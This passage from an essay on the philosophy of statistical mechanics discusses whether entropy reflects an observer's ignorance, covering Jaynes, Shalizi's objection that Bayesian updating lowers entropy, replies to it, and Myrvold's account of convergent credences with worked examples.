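This answers Albert's question but leaves open why the prediction comes true. An expectation of mixing can be justified and still be wrong, so if ours is right every morning, something about coffee must explain why.

Part of the explanation is the 10% probability of a hop. *Maximum Caliber* (Dixit, Wagoner and colleagues, 2017) applies the maximum-entropy rule to whole histories of a system instead of its state at one moment. For diffusion, this gives the full distribution of the number of particles that cross, a normal curve that agrees with experiments on small numbers of particles. In the milk example, the net flow averages 80 drops, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. But the calculation uses the hop probability as its constraint, and fixing that probability amounts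 to knowing how fast the substance diffuses. The diffusion rate is a property of milk and coffee, and would be much lower in cold syrup.

The other part concerns the microstate. Nearly all the microstates that fit a freshly poured cup lead to mixing, and the actual one isn't among the rare exceptions. If the 1,000 drops wander independently until they are well mixed, the probability of finding them all in the left half again is about 1 in 10³⁰¹. Defenders of the randomness reading treat "nearly all" as a fact about how cups of coffee come about. On the ignorance reading, it expresses only a judgement about how to distribute our credence, and the success of the prediction still needs a physical explanation.

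Jaynes's proof of the second law doesn't fill this gap. It shows that entropy can't fall in a reproducible process, but we know from experience, not from the proof, that pouring milk into coffee has a reproducible result.

### The same inference about the past

The same reasoning from ignorance of the microstate that correctly predicts the future also leads to a false conclusion about the past. Suppose that a cup of coffee has streaks of milk in it at noon. Nearly all the microstates that fit the streaks lead to coffee that is better mixed at 12:01. But the laws of mechanics work the same way in both directions of time, and reversing every velocity in a microstate gives another that fits the same streaks. Nearly all of these microstates therefore also come from coffee that was better mixed at 11:59. This would mean that the milk was separating from the coffee just before noon, when it was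 actually mixing in.

Jaynes could reply that our memory of pouring the milk is further information. But our memories and the half-empty jug are also part of the state at noon, and the same reasoning makes it more probable that they arose by accident from something more disordered. *The Five Problems of Irreversibility* (2020) describes this as a slide into scepticism. The usual response, the Past Hypothesis, is to assume that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. Since nothing came before that state, we can't make the same faulty inference from it.

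A follower of Jaynes can add the Past Hypothesis to the information and get the right conclusions about both the past and the future. But the hypothesis is a substantial claim about the early universe, and not knowing where the molecules are gives us no reason to believe it.

### Does watching a gas lower its entropy?

The cup of coffee had a past that we ignored. An observer who keeps a complete record has the opposite problem. In 2004, Shalizi, in *The Backwards Arrow of Time of the Coherently Bayesian Statistical Mechanic*, proved that three assumptions together make entropy fall as time passes, or at best stay the same:

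- The laws of motion are reversible, so that each microstate comes from exactly one earlier microstate.
- The observer learns by Bayes' theorem.
- The thermodynamic entropy of the system is the observer's uncertainty about its microstate.

Under the first assumption, uncertainty stays constant between observations. Under the second, each observation reduces it on average, unless the observation is pure noise. Under the third, entropy therefore falls as we learn more. Shalizi remarks that if this were right, watching a pot closely enough would keep it from boiling.

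An imaginary gas might, for example, have eight microstates, each a string of three binary digits from 000 to 111. Every second the first digit moves to the end, so 011 becomes 110. The observer can read only the first digit and starts out considering all eight strings equally probable. After three readings the observer has seen every digit and knows the microstate.

| Readings | Uncertainty by Bayes' theorem (bits) | Using only the latest reading (bits) |
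|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |

The last column shows the procedure Jaynes used in his proof of the second law, applying the maximum-entropy rule afresh to the final conditions. Shalizi objects that this discards evidence. If we apply the rule to all the readings as joint constraints, the uncertainty falls just as it does with Bayes' theorem.

He also accuses Jaynes of using a system's history only when it suits him. In a spin-echo experiment, which the physicist Erwin Hahn reported in 1950, magnetic nuclei start out aligned and then turn at slightly different rates until their magnetism cancels out. A radio pulse then brings the magnetism back, much as runners spread out around a track would come together again if told to turn and run back. Someone who knew only that the sample had no magnetism would not expect this. Jaynes concluded that we must take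 into account what we know of a system's history, and he restricted the second law to processes that start from complete equilibrium.

### Replies to Shalizi

*Bayesian thermodynamics, measurements and the arrow of time* (2013), a blog post, objects that a system we keep measuring is not closed, so the second law doesn't forbid its entropy from falling. The observer may have to raise entropy elsewhere to offset the decrease. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of memory raises entropy by at least k log 2, so erasing the record of three readings would raise entropy by at least as much as the readings had lowered it. Robertson and Prunkl note that many physicists treat this principle as beyond question, while some philosophers of physics reject its proofs. Even if it is true, we would still have to say that the gas's entropy fell because somebody looked at it, and a calorimeter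 would show no such fall.

The effect would be far too small to notice. A mole of argon at room temperature has an entropy of about 155 joules per kelvin, or 1.6 × 10²⁵ bits. A gauge accurate to one part in a million supplies at most about 20 bits per reading. Even with a million readings a second, each giving entirely new information, an observer would need about 25 billion years to learn the microstate. Shalizi's argument is about principle, however, so the small size of the decrease does not answer it.

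Bartolotta, Carroll and colleagues (2015), in *The Bayesian Second Law of Thermodynamics*, answer that a measurement should change our beliefs about the past as well as the present. After three readings, the observer of the eight-state gas can work out which string it started with. The uncertainty about the initial state is then zero, the same as the uncertainty about the present state, so there is no decrease from one to the other. The table shows a fall because it compares what the observer knew at different times, rather than the gas itself at different times.

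They replace entropy with the cross entropy, −∫ρₘ log ρ, for systems in contact with their surroundings. Here ρ is the distribution without the measurement and ρₘ is the distribution after taking it into account. In one simulation, a weight on a spring jiggles in equilibrium with a heat bath, and at the end it is measured to be unusually far from its resting point. Its updated entropy has fallen by 1.61, while the heat given off is −0.40. The sum is −2.01, although under the ordinary second law it can't be negative. Using the cross entropy, which rises by 0.46, makes the sum 0.06. This restores a law for an observer who learns, but it replaces the observer's own uncertainty with a different quantity.

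Jaynes's 1992 definition suggests a more direct reply. He defined the entropy of a system as the greatest entropy of any distribution that agrees with the quantities we have chosen to define the macrostate. It is therefore the uncertainty of someone who knows only the present values of those quantities, not that of an actual observer who has kept a record. Alice can remember every past reading, update her credences by Bayes' theorem, and still calculate the entropy that determines what she can do with her pistons.

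This means rejecting Shalizi's third assumption, the one he would drop too. He takes entropy to be the logarithm of the phase-space volume that fits the current macrostate, and says that a Bayesian can agree. The two definitions then give the same number for a gas in equilibrium, though one refers to a volume and the other to an imaginary person's ignorance. Neither depends on what any actual person knows.

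### Positions in between

Some physicists still defend a thoroughly epistemic second law. In lecture slides, Buscemi calls it "a law of logic" and describes the growth of entropy as an arrow of inference. On this view, reversing a process means inferring the earlier state from the later one by Bayes' theorem. We can do this without a prior for the eight-state gas, because each string comes from only one other. But if we see a die after it has been shaken thoroughly, we learn nothing about how it lay before and have only our prior to go on. This explains why some processes are harder to infer backwards than forwards, but not why there was any unmixed milk to start with.

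Wallace (2024) defends bare probabilism, the view that Gibbs's statistical mechanics consists only of its probabilistic claims about systems. Wallace holds that working physicists already understand it this way. Critics object that bare probabilities give thermodynamics no adequate foundation, and Wallace replies that they misunderstand the place of thermodynamics in modern physics.

Robertson and Prunkl keep Jaynes's point about argon but reject the label "subjective". On their view, entropy limits the work someone can extract with a given set of operations. They compare it with time in relativity. The time between two events differs between reference frames, but everyone agrees on what it is in any particular frame. Likewise, Alice and Bob can agree that the entropy of mixing is 5.76 joules per kelvin relative to her equipment and zero relative to his. Jaynes had used relativity to make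 a similar point about information, but the comparison fits equipment better, because Bob can be mistaken about what he knows of argon without changing what his pistons do.

They also disagree with James Clerk Maxwell, who thought that the second law holds only because we are too clumsy to handle molecules one by one. Experimenters can now handle single molecules, and this hasn't raised the maximum efficiency of engines. An engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin still can't turn more than half of its heat into work. They argue that the second law therefore doesn't just reflect the limits of human skill.

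Myrvold's *Beyond Chance and Credence* (2021) starts with credences about a system's initial state and uses the laws of motion to calculate the credences they imply about its later state. As Gill noted of coin tossing, people who disagree about the initial state can end up nearly agreeing about the result. The resulting probabilities depend on both the initial credences and the laws of motion, so they are neither pure credences nor pure chances.

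Suppose a wheel is half red and half white, with the red half about to pass a pointer. The wheel turns between 10 and 11 times a second. One person considers all speeds in that range equally probable. Another considers higher speeds more probable, with a probability density that rises steadily from zero at 10 turns a second.

| Time | Probability of red, first person | Probability of red, second person |
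|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 seconds | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| 100 seconds | 0.5 | 0.4975 |

The two people still disagree about the speed as much as ever, but after 100 seconds their disagreement hardly affects their opinion about the colour. A gas is similar if its molecules scramble the details of their starting positions. By Liouville's theorem, different distributions over microstates never merge, but they can come to give the same predictions about the pressure.

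This partly explains why everyone's predictions about coffee succeed, whatever they believe about the molecules. The explanation still requires starting credences that are reasonably spread out. Someone who is certain that the wheel turns exactly 10.003 times a second will give red a probability of 1 after 100 seconds. For a real gas, physicists also have to show that the molecules scramble the details quickly enough, a kind of question about dynamics that Jaynes had hoped to avoid.
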